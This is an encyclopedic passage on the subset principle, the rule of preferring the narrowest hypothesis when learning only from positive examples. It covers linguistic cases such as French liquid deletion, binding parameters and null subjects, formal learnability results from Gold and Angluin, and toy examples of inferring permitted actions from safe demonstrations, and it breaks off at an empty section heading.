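# The subset principle: choosing the narrowest hypothesis when all examples are positive

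## The problem of learning from examples of what is allowed

The subset principle is a rule for learning when every example shows something that is allowed. A learner following it never adopts a hypothesis if a narrower one, contained entirely within it, fits the same examples. Linguists took up the principle in the early 1980s to explain how children could learn the limits of a language from the sentences they hear. The idea is also part of inductive inference, the mathematical study of how learners derive general rules from finite sets of examples.

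The learner is trying to find a *target set*, such as the grammatical sentences of a language or the actions that are permitted. A *positive example* is an item known to belong to this set, and a *negative example* is an item known to lie outside it. The *hypothesis class* contains all the candidate sets the learner can consider.

Suppose a dial can take any value from 0 to 100, and the permitted values form a single interval whose ends the learner does not know. The hypothesis class is then all intervals within [0, 100], end points included. The learner sees that 20, 35 and 41 are permitted. Infinitely many intervals contain all three values.

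Let the true interval be [15, 50]. A learner who guesses [0, 100] is wrong about 65 of the dial's 100 units and will stay wrong, because every further positive example comes from [15, 50] and so falls inside the guess. This learner has *overgeneralized*, accepting items outside the target set. A learner who guesses [20, 41] is wrong about the 14 units between 15 and 20 and between 41 and 50. This is *undergeneralization*, rejecting items that belong to the target set. But an example of 17 or 46 contradicts the narrow guess, and the learner can then widen the interval to include it.

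A guess can also be too narrow at one end and too broad at the other. If the learner guesses [18, 70], an allowed value of 16 refutes the guess but doesn't show that the values from 50 to 70 are forbidden. Only a negative example could show that directly.

### Why linguists met the problem

Adults rarely tell young children which sentences are ungrammatical, yet children learn grammars that exclude some sentences. English speakers accept both *give a painting to the museum* and *give the museum a painting*, but while they accept *donate a painting to the museum*, they balk at *donate the museum a painting*. A child who concluded from verbs like *give* that all such verbs allow both orders would hear nothing to contradict this, since nobody says the bad sentence to point out that it is bad. The psychologist Martin Braine discussed the general problem in 1971 and the linguist C. L. Baker in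 1979; linguists often call it Baker's paradox.

More examples of the same kind would not remove the problem. Pinker (1979) explained in *Formal models of language learning* that any finite set of sentences fits infinitely many grammars, which differ in what other sentences they allow. Pinker's example was a sample of one sentence, "the dog barks". It could come from English, the language of all three-word strings, or the language of all article-noun-verb sequences. It could also come from a language containing only that sentence, or one containing that sentence and everything in one day's *New York Times*. Further sentences eliminate some candidates but still leave infinitely many.

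Pinker also listed conditions that a theory of language learning has to meet, including that it must account for children's success and must not rely on information that children do not get. Together, these two conditions make the lack of negative examples a serious problem for the theory. In the formal literature, a learner who receives only sentences of the language learns from "text", and one who is also told which strings are not sentences learns from an "informant". E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem about learnability depends on this difference.

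### From French pronunciation to a general rule

An early version of the subset principle came from phonology, the study of sound patterns. French speakers may drop an *l* or *r* at the end of a word when it follows a consonant such as *b* or *t*. The French word for "table" can be pronounced *tabl* or *tab*, and the word for "four" can be *katr* or *kat*. The word for "station" is always *gar*, never *ga*, because its *r* follows a vowel. In 1981, François Dell asked how a child could learn the limits of this rule.

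The obvious way to choose between two grammars that could both generate the data was, at the time, to prefer the shorter one, as in Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle's *The Sound Pattern of English* (1968). *Approaching explanatory adequacy in phonology using Minimum Description Length* (Rasin, Berger and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens to a child who does this. At first the child stores *tabl* and *tab* as separate entries. After enough such pairs, it takes less space to store one form of each word and add an optional deletion rule, so the preference for short grammars helps the child find the rule. But a rule that deletes any *l* or *r* is shorter than one that also specifies where deletion may happen, and both rules generate everything the child hears. The child therefore settles on the unrestricted rule and accepts *ga*.

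Nothing the child hears later will correct this, because the rule is optional. A grammar with optional deletion also allows a speaker to keep the *r* in *gar*. If deletion were obligatory, hearing *gar* once would refute the unrestricted version. On its own, the preference for short grammars leads to even worse results. Rasin and colleagues describe an extremely short grammar, with an empty dictionary entry and optional rules that insert any sound, which generates every string of sounds in the language and a great many that are not in it.

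Dell proposed that if two grammars both generate the data, and one generates a proper subset of what the other does (the other generates all the same forms and more), the learner should prefer the one with the smaller output. For French, this correctly picks the restricted rule. Rasin, Berger and colleagues write in *Learning phonological optionality and opacity from distributional evidence* that Dell's solution "came to be known as the subset principle".

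In syntax, the rule is chiefly Robert Berwick's. An early account, Lust's *Universal Grammar as a Model of the Initial State*, attributes the formal case for the rule to the computer scientist Dana Angluin's 1980 work, and the claim that children follow it when acquiring language to Berwick. He developed it in his 1982 MIT doctoral thesis, *Locality principles and the acquisition of syntactic knowledge*, and in a 1985 book. Berwick's learner guesses the narrowest language that fits the positive examples so far. In 1987, Rita Manzini and Kenneth Wexler restated the rule for *parameters*, the finite set of innate choices whose settings distinguish one grammar from another. Their learner picks the setting that gives the smallest language that fits the data.

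The rule can be put exactly. Write *D* for the examples seen so far. The learner may not adopt a hypothesis *H* if the class contains some *H′* with

*D* ⊆ *H′* ⊊ *H*,

that is, if *H′* covers all the examples and is a proper subset of *H*. A hypothesis that fits the data and contains no smaller one that also fits is a *minimal hypothesis*, and the rule leaves the learner only these.

If a minimal hypothesis is wrong, a positive example can refute it, which was not true of [0, 100] in the dial example. Suppose that *H* is minimal but wrong, and that the true set *T* is in the class. All the examples came from *T*, so *T* fits them, and since *H* is minimal, *T* cannot be a proper subset of *H*. Because *T* also differs from *H*, it has at least one member outside *H*, and that member will refute *H* if the learner ever meets it. The argument assumes that *D* contains every example so far.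 This is a strong assumption about a child's memory, and later versions of the rule weaken it.

### "Do not pick the superset" and "pick the smaller of the two"

Some of the wordings above are prohibitions against picking the superset, and others are instructions to pick the smaller of two hypotheses. These are not equivalent, but both lead a learner to choose [20, 41] over [0, 100]. They also agree when the learner considers all intervals, because [20, 41] lies inside every other interval that contains 20, 35 and 41. A hypothesis that fits the data and lies inside every other one that fits is called the *least hypothesis*, and there is at most one.

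Now suppose the learner knows that the permitted interval is exactly 30 units long. Every interval from [11, 41] to [20, 50] fits the three examples, and none of them contains another. All are minimal and there is no least one. A learner who only has to avoid supersets may take any of them, and further examples can refute whichever it takes if it is wrong. A learner with orders to pick the smallest has nothing to pick. (Some classes offer no minimal hypothesis at all. If the intervals leave out their end points, the learner can always shave a little more off a guess and still cover 20 and 41.)

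Manzini and Wexler could speak of the smallest language because they assumed that the settings of a parameter always generate languages that nest one inside another. Where that assumption fails, the learner can still avoid choosing a language when a smaller one inside it fits the examples, but the instruction to choose the smallest language may not make sense, because there may not be one. The learner also has to compare hypotheses across the whole class, not just one pair. Suppose the truth is [15, 50]. A learner who compares only [0, 100] with [10, 60] and takes the smaller still overgeneralizes, because [10, 60] contains all of [15, 50] and more.

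### What the rule compares

The subset principle compares grammars by the sets of sentences they generate, regardless of how restrictive their rules look or how piecemeal the learning is. It is easily mistaken for a general preference for caution. Brian MacWhinney, a psychologist who studies child language, described it in a mailing-list discussion as always favoring the narrowest grammar, and grouped it with theories in which children learn item by item. Gordon (2014) replied in *'learning paths' instead of parameters* that this gets the logic wrong.

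Gordon gives the example of two grammars that differ only in whether a rule is optional or obligatory. The grammar with the optional rule generates the larger language, because it allows sentences both with and without the rule applied. So the learner should start with the obligatory rule, even though it is the more sweeping of the two. Following the principle can also require the learner to generalize a lot from little evidence. If the only hypotheses for the dial were [10, 60] and [0, 100], a learner who had seen only the value 20 would have to adopt all of [10, 60], a range of 50 units.

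Gordon explains the size of a language as the number of sentences it generates, which could also mislead readers into comparing languages by counting their sentences. The principle compares sets by inclusion. Two languages may both have infinitely many sentences while one lies wholly inside the other, and one set may have fewer members than another without lying inside it. Suppose the dial takes only whole numbers and the learner has seen 20 and 40. Both the 51 even numbers from 0 to 100 and the 21 whole numbers from 20 to 40 fit these examples. Neither set contains the other, so the principle gives no reason to prefer the smaller one. If the learner chooses the wrong set, a value such as 50 or 21 will expose the error. Gordon makes the same point about the question that had started the discussion, whether the main word of a phrase comes before or after the words that depend on it. The languages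 in question appear to overlap without nesting, so the principle cannot be used to choose between them.

The learner's choice therefore depends on which sets the class contains, and a rich class can make the learner undergeneralize badly. Of Pinker's candidates for "the dog barks", the language containing only that sentence is a subset of all the others, so a learner who can consider it must adopt it. In a milder case, the French child has heard *sabl* ("sand") but by accident has not yet heard *sab*. After many pairs like *tabl* and *tab*, one would expect the child to accept *sab* anyway. But a grammar that memorizes the forms heard so far also fits the data, and it generates a proper subset of what the correct grammar generates, so a strict follower of the principle has to prefer it.

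Rasin and colleagues regard this as the opposite of the problem with short grammars. They propose minimum description length, in which the learner minimizes the sum of the grammar's length and the length of the data when encoded with that grammar. A long list of memorized words makes the grammar too long, and a grammar that allows *ga* makes the encoded data too long, because the learner must specify, for every *l* and *r* in the data, whether deletion has applied.

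A learner can also discover limits without correction by using *indirect negative evidence*, which means inferring that something is not allowed because it was expected in the data and never appeared. A child learning Catalan might notice that no word ends in a nasal followed by a stop, as in *-nt*, and conclude that the language does not permit such endings. These inferences give a learner some way to retreat from a guess that is too wide. The subset principle was meant for learners who cannot make them, or for theorists who do not want to rely on them.

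An agent that has seen only safe behavior is in much the same position as the child. It must infer the *permitted set*, the behaviors that satisfy all the true constraints, from *safe demonstrations*, recorded behaviors known to have broken no constraint. The forum post *Learning a concept using only positive examples* discusses a toy version in which the examples are burritos, and giving more of them is meant to show that more variation is acceptable. If the agent's guess is too narrow, it will refuse harmless actions until a demonstration includes one. No demonstration will contradict a guess that is too wide, so the first sign of that error may be an accident.

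## What can be proved about the narrowest hypothesis

### Gold's theorem

A learner who guesses narrowly can widen the guess later, but the widening might never end. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold defined success for a learner. The learner receives an endless sequence of sentences from the target language, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every sentence of the language eventually appears. It guesses a language after each sentence, and it succeeds if it eventually settles on the correct language for good. It need not know that it has settled, and usually it can't, because the next sentence might force another change. A class of languages is *learnable* if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class, whatever order the sentences come in.

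By this standard, the class of all finite languages is learnable. The learner guesses exactly the sentences it has seen so far, and once every sentence in the language has appeared, the guess is right and stays right. Gold proved that adding a single infinite language makes the class unlearnable. Pinker explains why with two learners. If the target is the infinite language, a learner that guesses only the sentences it has seen will keep changing its guess forever. If the target is finite, a learner that guesses the infinite language will be wrong and will never find out.

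The full proof shows that no mixture of these strategies works, such as guessing finite languages for a while and then switching to the infinite one. Let the infinite language consist of the sentences *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on, and suppose that some learner succeeds on every finite language.

1. Show the learner *s*₁ again and again. This is a legitimate presentation of the language {*s*₁}, so at some point the learner must guess {*s*₁}.
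2. Then show it *s*₂ again and again. The whole sequence could be a presentation of {*s*₁, *s*₂}, so at some point the learner must guess that.
3. Continue in the same way with *s*₃, *s*₄ and the rest. The resulting sequence contains every sentence of the infinite language, so it is a legitimate presentation of that language. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it fails.

The regular languages and the context-free languages, two standard classes in computer science, each include all the finite languages and many infinite ones, so neither class is learnable from positive examples alone. Both become learnable when the learner also gets negative examples, because it can then go through a list of candidates and discard each one that an example contradicts.

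The theorem assumes that the sentences may come in the worst possible order, that the learner must identify the language exactly, and that any finite language is a candidate. Pinker describes ways to learn from positive examples by relaxing these assumptions, such as giving the learner information about the order or probability of sentences, accepting an approximation, or restricting the class. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) instead changes the goal from identifying the language to producing new valid sentences, which is possible for any list of infinite candidate languages. The subset principle keeps Gold's goal of identifying the language, so it can help only if the class is restricted.

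### Angluin's condition and the price of caution

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which classes are learnable. Each language *L* in the class must have a *telltale*, as it is now called, which is a finite set of sentences from *L* that no proper subset of *L* in the class contains. Once the telltale has appeared, *L* is a minimal hypothesis as long as it fits the data. In Gold's example the infinite language has no telltale, because any finite set of its sentences is itself a smaller language in the class. If the learner is a computer program, there must also be a program that lists the members of each telltale, although it need not indicate when the list is complete.

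Angluin's learner may guess too broadly because it can act on a telltale that is only partly listed. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, compare it with *conservative* learners, which keep a guess until an example contradicts it. If a conservative learner guessed a proper superset of the target, no example would contradict the guess, so a successful conservative learner never makes one. The survey reports a proof by Lange and Zeugmann that some families of languages can be learned from positive examples by a computable learner but not by a conservative computable learner.

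The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve this problem for every program. For each program, the class contains an infinite language whose sentences we can number 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the program stops after *t* steps, the class also contains the finite languages made up of sentences 0 to *m*, for every *m* from 1 to *t*. An ordinary learner can guess the infinite language while the program is running, and switch to a finite one if the program stops.

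Suppose that a learner succeeded on this class without ever guessing a proper superset of the target. If it is shown the sentences in order, its guess must eventually include all those shown so far, from 0 to some *m*, and also the next one, because the infinite language might be the target. If the program were going to stop after *m* steps or more, sentences 0 to *m* would form a language in the class, and the learner would have guessed a proper superset of it. So the program either stops in fewer than *m* steps or never stops, and running it for *m* steps shows which. The learner could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, so it cannot be computable.

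A learner with unlimited computing power would lose nothing by being cautious. It could wait until the examples included the complete telltale of a language that fits them all, and then guess the first such language on its list. This guess can't be a proper superset of the target, because the target would then be a smaller language containing the guess's telltale, which the definition of a telltale rules out. Lange and colleagues explain that a computable conservative learner needs a program that lists the telltale of any given language and then stops.

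*Characterizations of Class Preserving Monotonic and Dual Monotonic Language Learning* (Zeugmann, Lange and Kapur, 1992) also covers learners whose every new guess must contain the previous one. These can learn even less than conservative learners. For example, if the dial's permitted interval is exactly 30 units long and the learner guesses [11, 41] and then sees 45, its next guess must start at 15 or higher. It would have to give up the values below 15, which the requirement forbids.

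### When there is a least hypothesis

The same dial shows that avoiding proper supersets is not enough to avoid all overgeneralization. If the permitted interval is [15, 45] and the learner guesses [11, 41], the guess is minimal for the examples 20, 35 and 41, but it accepts forbidden values between 11 and 15. To be sure of accepting nothing forbidden, the learner can use the *closure* of the examples, which is the intersection of all the hypotheses that fit them. For a set of examples *D*,

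*C*(*D*) = ⋂ { *H* in the class : *D* ⊆ *H* }.

Suppose that the true set *T* is in the class and that every example in *D* belongs to *T*. Then *T* is one of the sets in the intersection, so *C*(*D*) ⊆ *T*, and everything in the closure is permitted. The proof requires both premises, but no assumption about how many examples there are, their order or how representative they are.

No larger set carries the same guarantee, because for any item outside *C*(*D*), some hypothesis fits every example but excludes that item. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) base their account of learning from positive examples on this distinction between the items the learner must accept, given the examples, and all others.

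If *C*(*D*) is in the class, it is the least hypothesis. It is always in the class when the class is *closed under intersection*, meaning that whenever hypotheses have members in common, those members also form a hypothesis. The intervals on the dial have this property, because any overlap between intervals is also an interval. In such a class the learner can also forget old examples. Any hypothesis that contains the old examples contains their closure, so the closure of the old guess together with a new example is the same as the closure of all the examples. For example, a learner that has guessed [20, 41] and then sees 46 can update its guess to [20, 46] without remembering that it saw 35.

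The class of intervals exactly 30 units long is not closed under intersection. The closure of 20, 35 and 41 is [20, 41], which is 21 units long and so not in the class. A learner that may only guess hypotheses from the class is called *proper*. An *improper* learner may also guess other sets, so it can choose [20, 41] and keep the guarantee.

The guarantee does not limit undergeneralization. Limiting it requires examples that are representative in some way, such as independent draws from one continuous distribution over the permitted interval. The next example then falls outside the range of the first *n* only if it is the smallest or largest of all *n* + 1, which has probability 2/(*n* + 1), or 2 percent after 99 examples.

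For other classes, undergeneralization can persist however many examples there are. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) restates a result from 1987 and 1990 about learners that see only positive examples, must never accept a forbidden item and may miss a small share of the permitted ones. Whether such learners can succeed depends on the *VC dimension* of the class of all intersections of hypotheses. This is the largest number of items that the sets in the class can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, since no interval accepts the outer two of three values and rejects the middle one. If the VC dimension is finite, the number of examples needed has an upper limit that holds for every target and every distribution of examples.

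### Two procedures for finding it

Gordon Plotkin's *A Note on Inductive Generalization* (1970) gives a procedure for finding the narrowest pattern that covers two logical expressions. The procedure compares the expressions position by position, keeps whatever is the same and puts a variable wherever they differ, reusing the same variable if the same pair of terms recurs. For *swap(red, blue, red)* and *swap(green, white, green)*, the result is *swap(X, Y, X)*, because red is paired with green in both the first and third positions. The pattern *swap(X, Y, Z)* also covers both expressions, but it is broader because it doesn't require the first and third terms to match. Plotkin called the result of the procedure the *least general generalization*. Any other pattern that covers both expressions also covers everything this one does.

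Find-S, which Tom Mitchell presented in the textbook *Machine Learning* (1997), finds the narrowest hypothesis when examples are lists of attributes. A hypothesis gives each attribute either one required value or "any". The procedure starts with a hypothesis that accepts nothing, copies the first positive example, and then changes a required value to "any" whenever a new positive example has a different value there. It ignores negative examples. Suppose a building has a rule about deliveries. Deliveries may come in the morning, afternoon or evening, to the front or back door, and by van, bicycle or truck, which makes 18 combinations.

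| Permitted delivery | Guess after seeing it | Combinations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| morning, back door, van | morning, back door, van | 1 |
| morning, back door, bicycle | morning, back door, any vehicle | 3 |
| afternoon, back door, van | any time, back door, any vehicle | 9 |

After three examples, the learner accepts six combinations it has never seen, including a truck at the back door in the evening. If the true rule is in the class, all six are permitted, because every rule in the class that allows the three examples also allows these six. But the true rule could be "back door, and never in the evening", which no hypothesis in the class can express. The learner would then be wrong to accept evening deliveries, and no permitted delivery would ever reveal the mistake.

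### Classes with no least hypothesis

One might try to repair this by allowing richer rules. Let a hypothesis consist of two of the old ones joined by "or", and suppose that the learner has seen these deliveries:

- morning, back door, van
- morning, front door, bicycle
- evening, back door, bicycle

At least two of the three deliveries must fall under the same half of the rule. If the learner groups the first two, it accepts every morning delivery, plus the third delivery. Grouping the first and third gives every back-door delivery, plus the second. Grouping the last two gives every bicycle delivery, plus the first. All three hypotheses are minimal, and none contains another. According to *Proper Learning of k-term DNF Formulas from Satisfying Assignments*, earlier work by Balas Natarajan implies that no proper learner can learn rules of this form efficiently without accepting forbidden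 items. The usual workaround is to let the learner choose its guesses from a different, larger class of rules.

Picking at random among the fitting hypotheses sometimes helps. Suppose exactly two items are permitted, item 0 is one of them, and the learner has seen only item 0. A proper learner has to name a second item and may well be wrong. But if it picks that item at random from a thousand candidates, the chance that it accepts any particular forbidden item is at most one in a thousand. Ben-David and colleagues show more generally that a proper learner can keep its errors small from positive examples alone if and only if the class has finite VC dimension and the learner can spread its guesses over fitting hypotheses so that it rarely accepts any particular item outside the closure. For some classes, a learner that chooses at random can succeed although no deterministic learner can. Random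 choice gives a weaker guarantee than the closure, because the learner may still accept forbidden items at a small rate.

There may also be no minimal hypothesis, as with the intervals that leave out their end points. Another example is the class whose *n*th hypothesis contains 0 and all whole numbers from *n* upward. If the learner has seen only 0, every hypothesis fits, and each contains a smaller one, so the subset principle rules them all out. The intersection of any two hypotheses is in the class, but the intersection of them all is {0}, which is not. So in an infinite class, checking the intersections of pairs isn't enough to show that there is always a narrowest hypothesis. This class is still learnable in Gold's sense. Once the learner has seen a number other than 0, it can always guess the hypothesis that starts at the smallest such number seen so far.

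A class that lets the learner memorize, like the French child's, reduces the closure to the examples, and so can a class of very simple hypotheses. Hanneke and colleagues consider a class containing the set of all items and, for each item, the set of everything except that item. Every unseen item is missing from some hypothesis that fits the data, so the closure contains only the examples. A proper learner who follows the subset principle would instead accept everything except one unseen item.

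### A speed limit that depends on the load

Suppose a vehicle's speed and load are permitted if they add up to at most 10, in suitable units, and neither can be negative. The learner doesn't know this rule but has seen three permitted pairs of speed and load: (2, 2), (8, 2) and (2, 8).

If the learner assumes separate ranges for speed and load, each hypothesis is a box. The smallest box that contains the examples runs from 2 to 8 in both directions, so the learner accepts (8, 8), which adds up to 16. The learner has followed the subset principle correctly, because this box is the least hypothesis in the class. The error comes from the class, which does not contain the true rule.

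Now suppose the learner assumes only that the permitted set is convex, meaning that if two points are permitted, so is every point on the straight line between them. The real permitted set is convex. The smallest convex set that contains the examples, their *convex hull*, is the triangle with the three examples as corners. Its longest side lies on the line where speed and load add up to 10, so every point in the triangle is permitted, and the learner does not accept (8, 8).

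The learner could instead assume that reducing the speed or the load of a permitted pair never makes it forbidden, which is also true of the real rule. The narrowest set is then an L-shaped region that contains everything up to (8, 2) and everything up to (2, 8). Neither this region nor the triangle is narrower in the sense of the subset principle, because only the region includes (0, 0) and only the triangle includes (5, 5). The last row of the table combines the two assumptions. The full permitted region has an area of 50.

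| The permitted set is assumed to be | Narrowest set containing the examples | Area | Forbidden area included |
|---|---|---|---|
| a box | a square | 36 | 18 |
| convex | a triangle | 18 | 0 |
| unaffected by reductions in speed or load | an L-shaped region | 28 | 0 |
| convex and unaffected by reductions | a five-sided region | 46 | 0 |

With both correct assumptions, three examples are enough to cover 92 percent of what is permitted. Adding hypotheses to a class can only shrink the closure, since there are more sets to intersect. If the learner is unsure which class is right, a larger one is safer, but it will generalize less.

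Choosing an arbitrary minimal hypothesis is also risky, even when the learner knows the right class. The true rule draws a straight line and permits everything on one side of it. If the class contains all rules of this kind, "speed at least 2" is a minimal hypothesis, because it fits the examples and no narrower rule in the class does. Yet it permits (8, 8) and even (100, 100). The closure is again the triangle, which is safe.

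But for rules of this kind, the closure can fail to cover new cases, however many examples there are. If all the safe examples lie on a circle, their convex hull is a polygon with its corners on the circle, and any new point on the circle falls outside it. Hanneke and colleagues show that such rules can be learned without accepting anything forbidden if the learner may ask whether particular points are permitted. It can look for a triangle that contains all the examples and ask about the corners. If all three are permitted, so is the whole triangle. Since an answer may be no, the learner no longer relies on positive examples alone.

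### The effect of a mislabeled example

The guarantee also assumes that every example is really permitted. Suppose the true interval on the dial is [15, 50] and someone mistakenly records 90 as permitted. A learner whose guess was [20, 41] widens it to [20, 90] and now accepts 40 units of forbidden values. Later examples can't undo this, because a new example can only rule out hypotheses, and with fewer sets to intersect, the closure stays the same or grows. A thousand correct examples between 15 and 50 would leave the upper end at 90. In the speed and load case, a single false report that (8, 8) was safe would expand the triangle to the whole square, half of which is forbidden.

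The learner can detect the error if the class is restrictive enough. If the learner knows that the interval is at most 40 units long, no hypothesis contains both 20 and 90, so one of the two must be wrong, though the learner doesn't know which.

A learner that knows at most *k* examples are mislabeled can recover the guarantee. For a range, the learner ignores the *k* smallest and the *k* largest values and accepts the range of the rest. At least one of the *k* + 1 largest values is permitted, so the upper end of this range can't be above the true limit, and likewise for the lower end. For other classes, the learner can compute the closure once for every way of leaving out *k* examples and accept only what all these closures have in common. At least one of them uses no mislabeled example and so lies inside the true set. This takes more data. With only the three pairs of speed and load, leaving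 out one at a time reduces the triangle to each of its sides. The three sides have no point in common, so a learner that allows for one error can't accept anything.

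## Evidence from comparing grammars

To apply the subset principle to human languages, linguists have to work out which grammars a child can consider and whether the languages those grammars generate fit inside one another. Manzini and Wexler tried to do this for words such as *himself* and *him*.

### Five limits on *himself* and *him*

In *John wants Tom to admire himself*, the word *himself* means Tom. In *John wants Tom to admire him*, the word *him* can mean John or somebody else, but not Tom. Words like *himself* are *reflexives*, and the phrase a reflexive or pronoun refers back to is its *antecedent*. In Noam Chomsky's 1981 binding theory, each of these words has a *governing category*, a stretch of the sentence around it. A reflexive must have its antecedent inside this stretch, and a pronoun must not. In both examples the governing category is the part after *wants*. The antecedent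 must also be high enough in the structure of the sentence. The subject of a clause qualifies, but *John* in *John's mother admires himself* doesn't, because it is only part of the subject.

A positive example here is a sentence together with its meaning. A child who hears *John wants Tom to admire him* learns nothing about the limits on whom *him* can refer to unless the child can tell whom the speaker means.

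Languages differ in how large the governing category is. In the Italian for "Alice saw Mario look at *sé* in the mirror", the reflexive *sé* can refer to Alice or Mario. In "Alice knew that Mario had looked at *sé* in the mirror", it can refer only to Mario. Riolfi (2017), in *A History of the Concept of Parameter in Generative Grammar*, describes how Manzini and Wexler used such sentences to build the *governing category parameter*, which has five values. Under each value, the governing category is the smallest phrase that contains the word, the element that governs it (such as a verb), and one further element that depends on the value.

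| Value | The further thing | Example | A reflexive can now also mean Alice in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a subject | English *himself* | none of the sentences below |
| b | an inflection position | Italian *sé* | Alice saw Mario look at *self* |
| c | a tense | Icelandic *hann* ("him") | Alice ordered Mario to shave *self* |
| d | an indicative tense | Icelandic *sig* | Alice says that Mario loves *self* (subjunctive) |
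| e | the tense of the main clause | Japanese *zibun* | Alice thinks that Mario hates *self* |

The inflection position is the place for tense and agreement in the structure of a clause. In this analysis, *to shave* has an inflection position but no tense, and *Mario look at* has no inflection position. The subjunctive is a verb form whose tense depends on the tense of the main clause.

A reflexive can refer to Alice in the sentence on its own row and in those above it. A pronoun can't refer to her in the sentence on its own row or in those above it. So the Icelandic pronoun *hann* can't refer to Jón in "Jón ordered me to shave *hann*", but it can in "Jón says that María loves *hann*".

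### Why the order reverses

Each requirement in the table is harder to meet than the one before. For example, any clause with a tense has an inflection position, and any clause with an inflection position has a subject. So the governing category under value b contains the one under value a, and so on up to value e, where it is the whole sentence.

If a reflexive has an antecedent inside the smaller category, that antecedent is inside the larger one too. Every sentence that value a permits is therefore also permitted by value b. For pronouns the reasoning runs the other way. If there is no antecedent anywhere in the larger category, there is none in the smaller one, so value b permits nothing that value a forbids. Writing *L*(a) for the sentences that value a permits, with their meanings, we get

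reflexives: *L*(a) ⊆ *L*(b) ⊆ *L*(c) ⊆ *L*(d) ⊆ *L*(e)

pronouns: *L*(e) ⊆ *L*(d) ⊆ *L*(c) ⊆ *L*(b) ⊆ *L*(a)

The subset principle therefore predicts that children start with value a for reflexives and value e for pronouns, whatever language they are learning. If a child learning Japanese hears "John thinks that Bill hates *zibun*" and can tell that *zibun* means John, the child has evidence against every value except e and can adopt e at once.

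For pronouns, a child learning English would have to move the whole way in the opposite direction, from value e to value a. *John says that Mary loves him*, where *him* means John, rules out value e. *They expect me to help them*, where *they* and *them* refer to the same people, rules out c and d. *Alice saw Mario look at her*, where *her* means Alice, rules out b. If children began with value a for pronouns, those learning Icelandic would think that *hann* could mean Jón in "Jón ordered me to shave *hann*", and no sentence they heard would rule this out.

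### The Subset Condition and the Independence Principle

Manzini and Wexler wanted the subset principle, together with the data, to settle every choice of a parameter value, which works only if the principle can rank any two values. They therefore proposed the *Subset Condition*, which requires that, for any two values of a parameter, the language generated under one is a subset of the language generated under the other. Schulte-Nafeh and Dussias, in *Parameters, Learnability, and the Null Subject Parameter*, point out that this is much stronger than Berwick's assumption. Berwick treated nesting as something that might arise between two values, whereas Manzini and Wexler required it of every possible parameter.

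Learnability doesn't require the Subset Condition, because positive examples can refute a wrong choice between two languages when neither contains the other. The condition is necessary only for the further claim that no principle other than the subset principle guides the choice.

The second claim, the *Independence Principle*, is that the values of one parameter nest in the same way whatever the values of the others. Manzini and Wexler's second parameter determines what kind of phrase can be an antecedent. English *himself* can refer back to a subject or an object, but *zibun* only to a subject, so in "John showed Mary pictures of *zibun*" the pictures are of John. The rules for *himself* and *zibun* do not nest, because only *himself* allows objects as antecedents and only *zibun* allows distant subjects. But the values of each parameter do nest when the other is held fixed. For example,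 a larger governing category adds sentences with reflexives and removes none, whether or not objects can be antecedents.

The Independence Principle requires the nesting under each parameter to stay the same however the others are set. The learner can then rank the values of each parameter without knowing the rest of the grammar. If the principle fails, the learner may need to set the parameters in a particular order.

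If a whole language had a single governing category value, changing it from a to b would add sentences with reflexives and remove sentences with pronouns, so neither language would be a subset of the other. Manzini and Wexler therefore attached the values to individual words. Icelandic requires this anyway, because *hann* and *sig* have different values.

The linguist Ken Safir objected in 1987 that giving each word its own parameter value solves overgeneralization but creates undergeneralization. Parameters were originally supposed to let a child learn many facts from one, but under this proposal a child who has learned the limits on *he* still has to learn those on *she* and *you*. Safir also noticed that reflexives that allow distant antecedents generally accept only subjects as antecedents, a connection that two independent parameters don't explain. Some differences between languages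 are also not about particular words. Whether verbs come before or after their objects is normally the same for all the verbs in a language, and neither order produces a subset of the sentences the other allows.

### The case of the missing subjects

Italian speakers can say *io lavoro* ("I work") or just *lavoro*, while English requires the subject. Linguists call this difference the *null-subject parameter*. If the parameter involved nothing else, English-type languages would be the more restrictive ones, and the subset principle would predict that all children start by assuming that subjects are required. Yet young children learning English say things like *Broke this* and *Want a house like that*.

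In 1986 the linguist Nina Hyams concluded that children start with the Italian-type setting. To explain how English-speaking children abandon it, Hyams relied on *expletives*, the meaningless subjects in *it is raining* and *there is a problem*. If Italian-type languages exclude expletives, the two types overlap instead of nesting, and a child who hears an expletive can infer that subjects are obligatory.

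Schulte-Nafeh and Dussias reply that this has to work for every language. If some language allowed both missing subjects and optional expletives, English-type languages could again be subsets of it, and a child who started with the larger language could not correct the mistake from positive examples alone. They also argue that German lacks the evidence Hyams needed, because it requires ordinary subjects but not expletives.

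Hyams later adopted a different version of the parameter, from Osvaldo Jaeggli and Safir, in which a language can omit subjects only if its verb forms are uniform. Either all the forms have endings, as in Italian, or none do, as in Chinese. English is mixed because it has both *sleep* and *sleeps*. Schulte-Nafeh and Dussias count uniform languages as the smaller ones, since a mixed language has both kinds of form. The principle therefore now favors starting with the setting that can allow missing subjects. But this argument compares verb forms, not sentences. A uniform language may allow subjectless sentences that a mixed language excludes, in which case neither language's set of sentences contains the other's.

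The subset principle favors obligatory subjects, favors optional subjects, or gives no answer, depending on how linguists describe the null-subject parameter. Children's omission of subjects can't confirm or refute the principle until linguists agree on that description.

Researchers also disagree about what the missing subjects mean. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued that English-speaking children know subjects are obligatory but have trouble producing long sentences. In recordings of three children, he found that verb phrases were longer when the subject was missing, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the children. Hyams had objected that children rarely leave out objects, which a general difficulty with length would not explain. Bloom answered that subjects usually convey what the listener already knows, so they are the best thing to drop. If Bloom is right, the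 missing subjects are not evidence against the original prediction.

Virginia Valian raised a problem for the view that children start by assuming subjects are obligatory. A child learning Italian with this setting might be unable to analyze a subjectless sentence, and so unable to learn from it. English poses the opposite danger, because adults say things like *Want a cookie?*. A child who took this as evidence that subjects are optional would be stuck with the larger language. Valian proposed that children have both settings available from the beginning.

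MacLaughlin (1995), in *Language acquisition and the Subset Principle*, reviewed this parameter and others that linguists had offered as cases of the principle. The others included one for whether a verb must be next to its object and one for which phrases block the movement of question words. MacLaughlin concluded that nobody had yet substantiated the assumption behind the principle.

### Words that do not fit the scale

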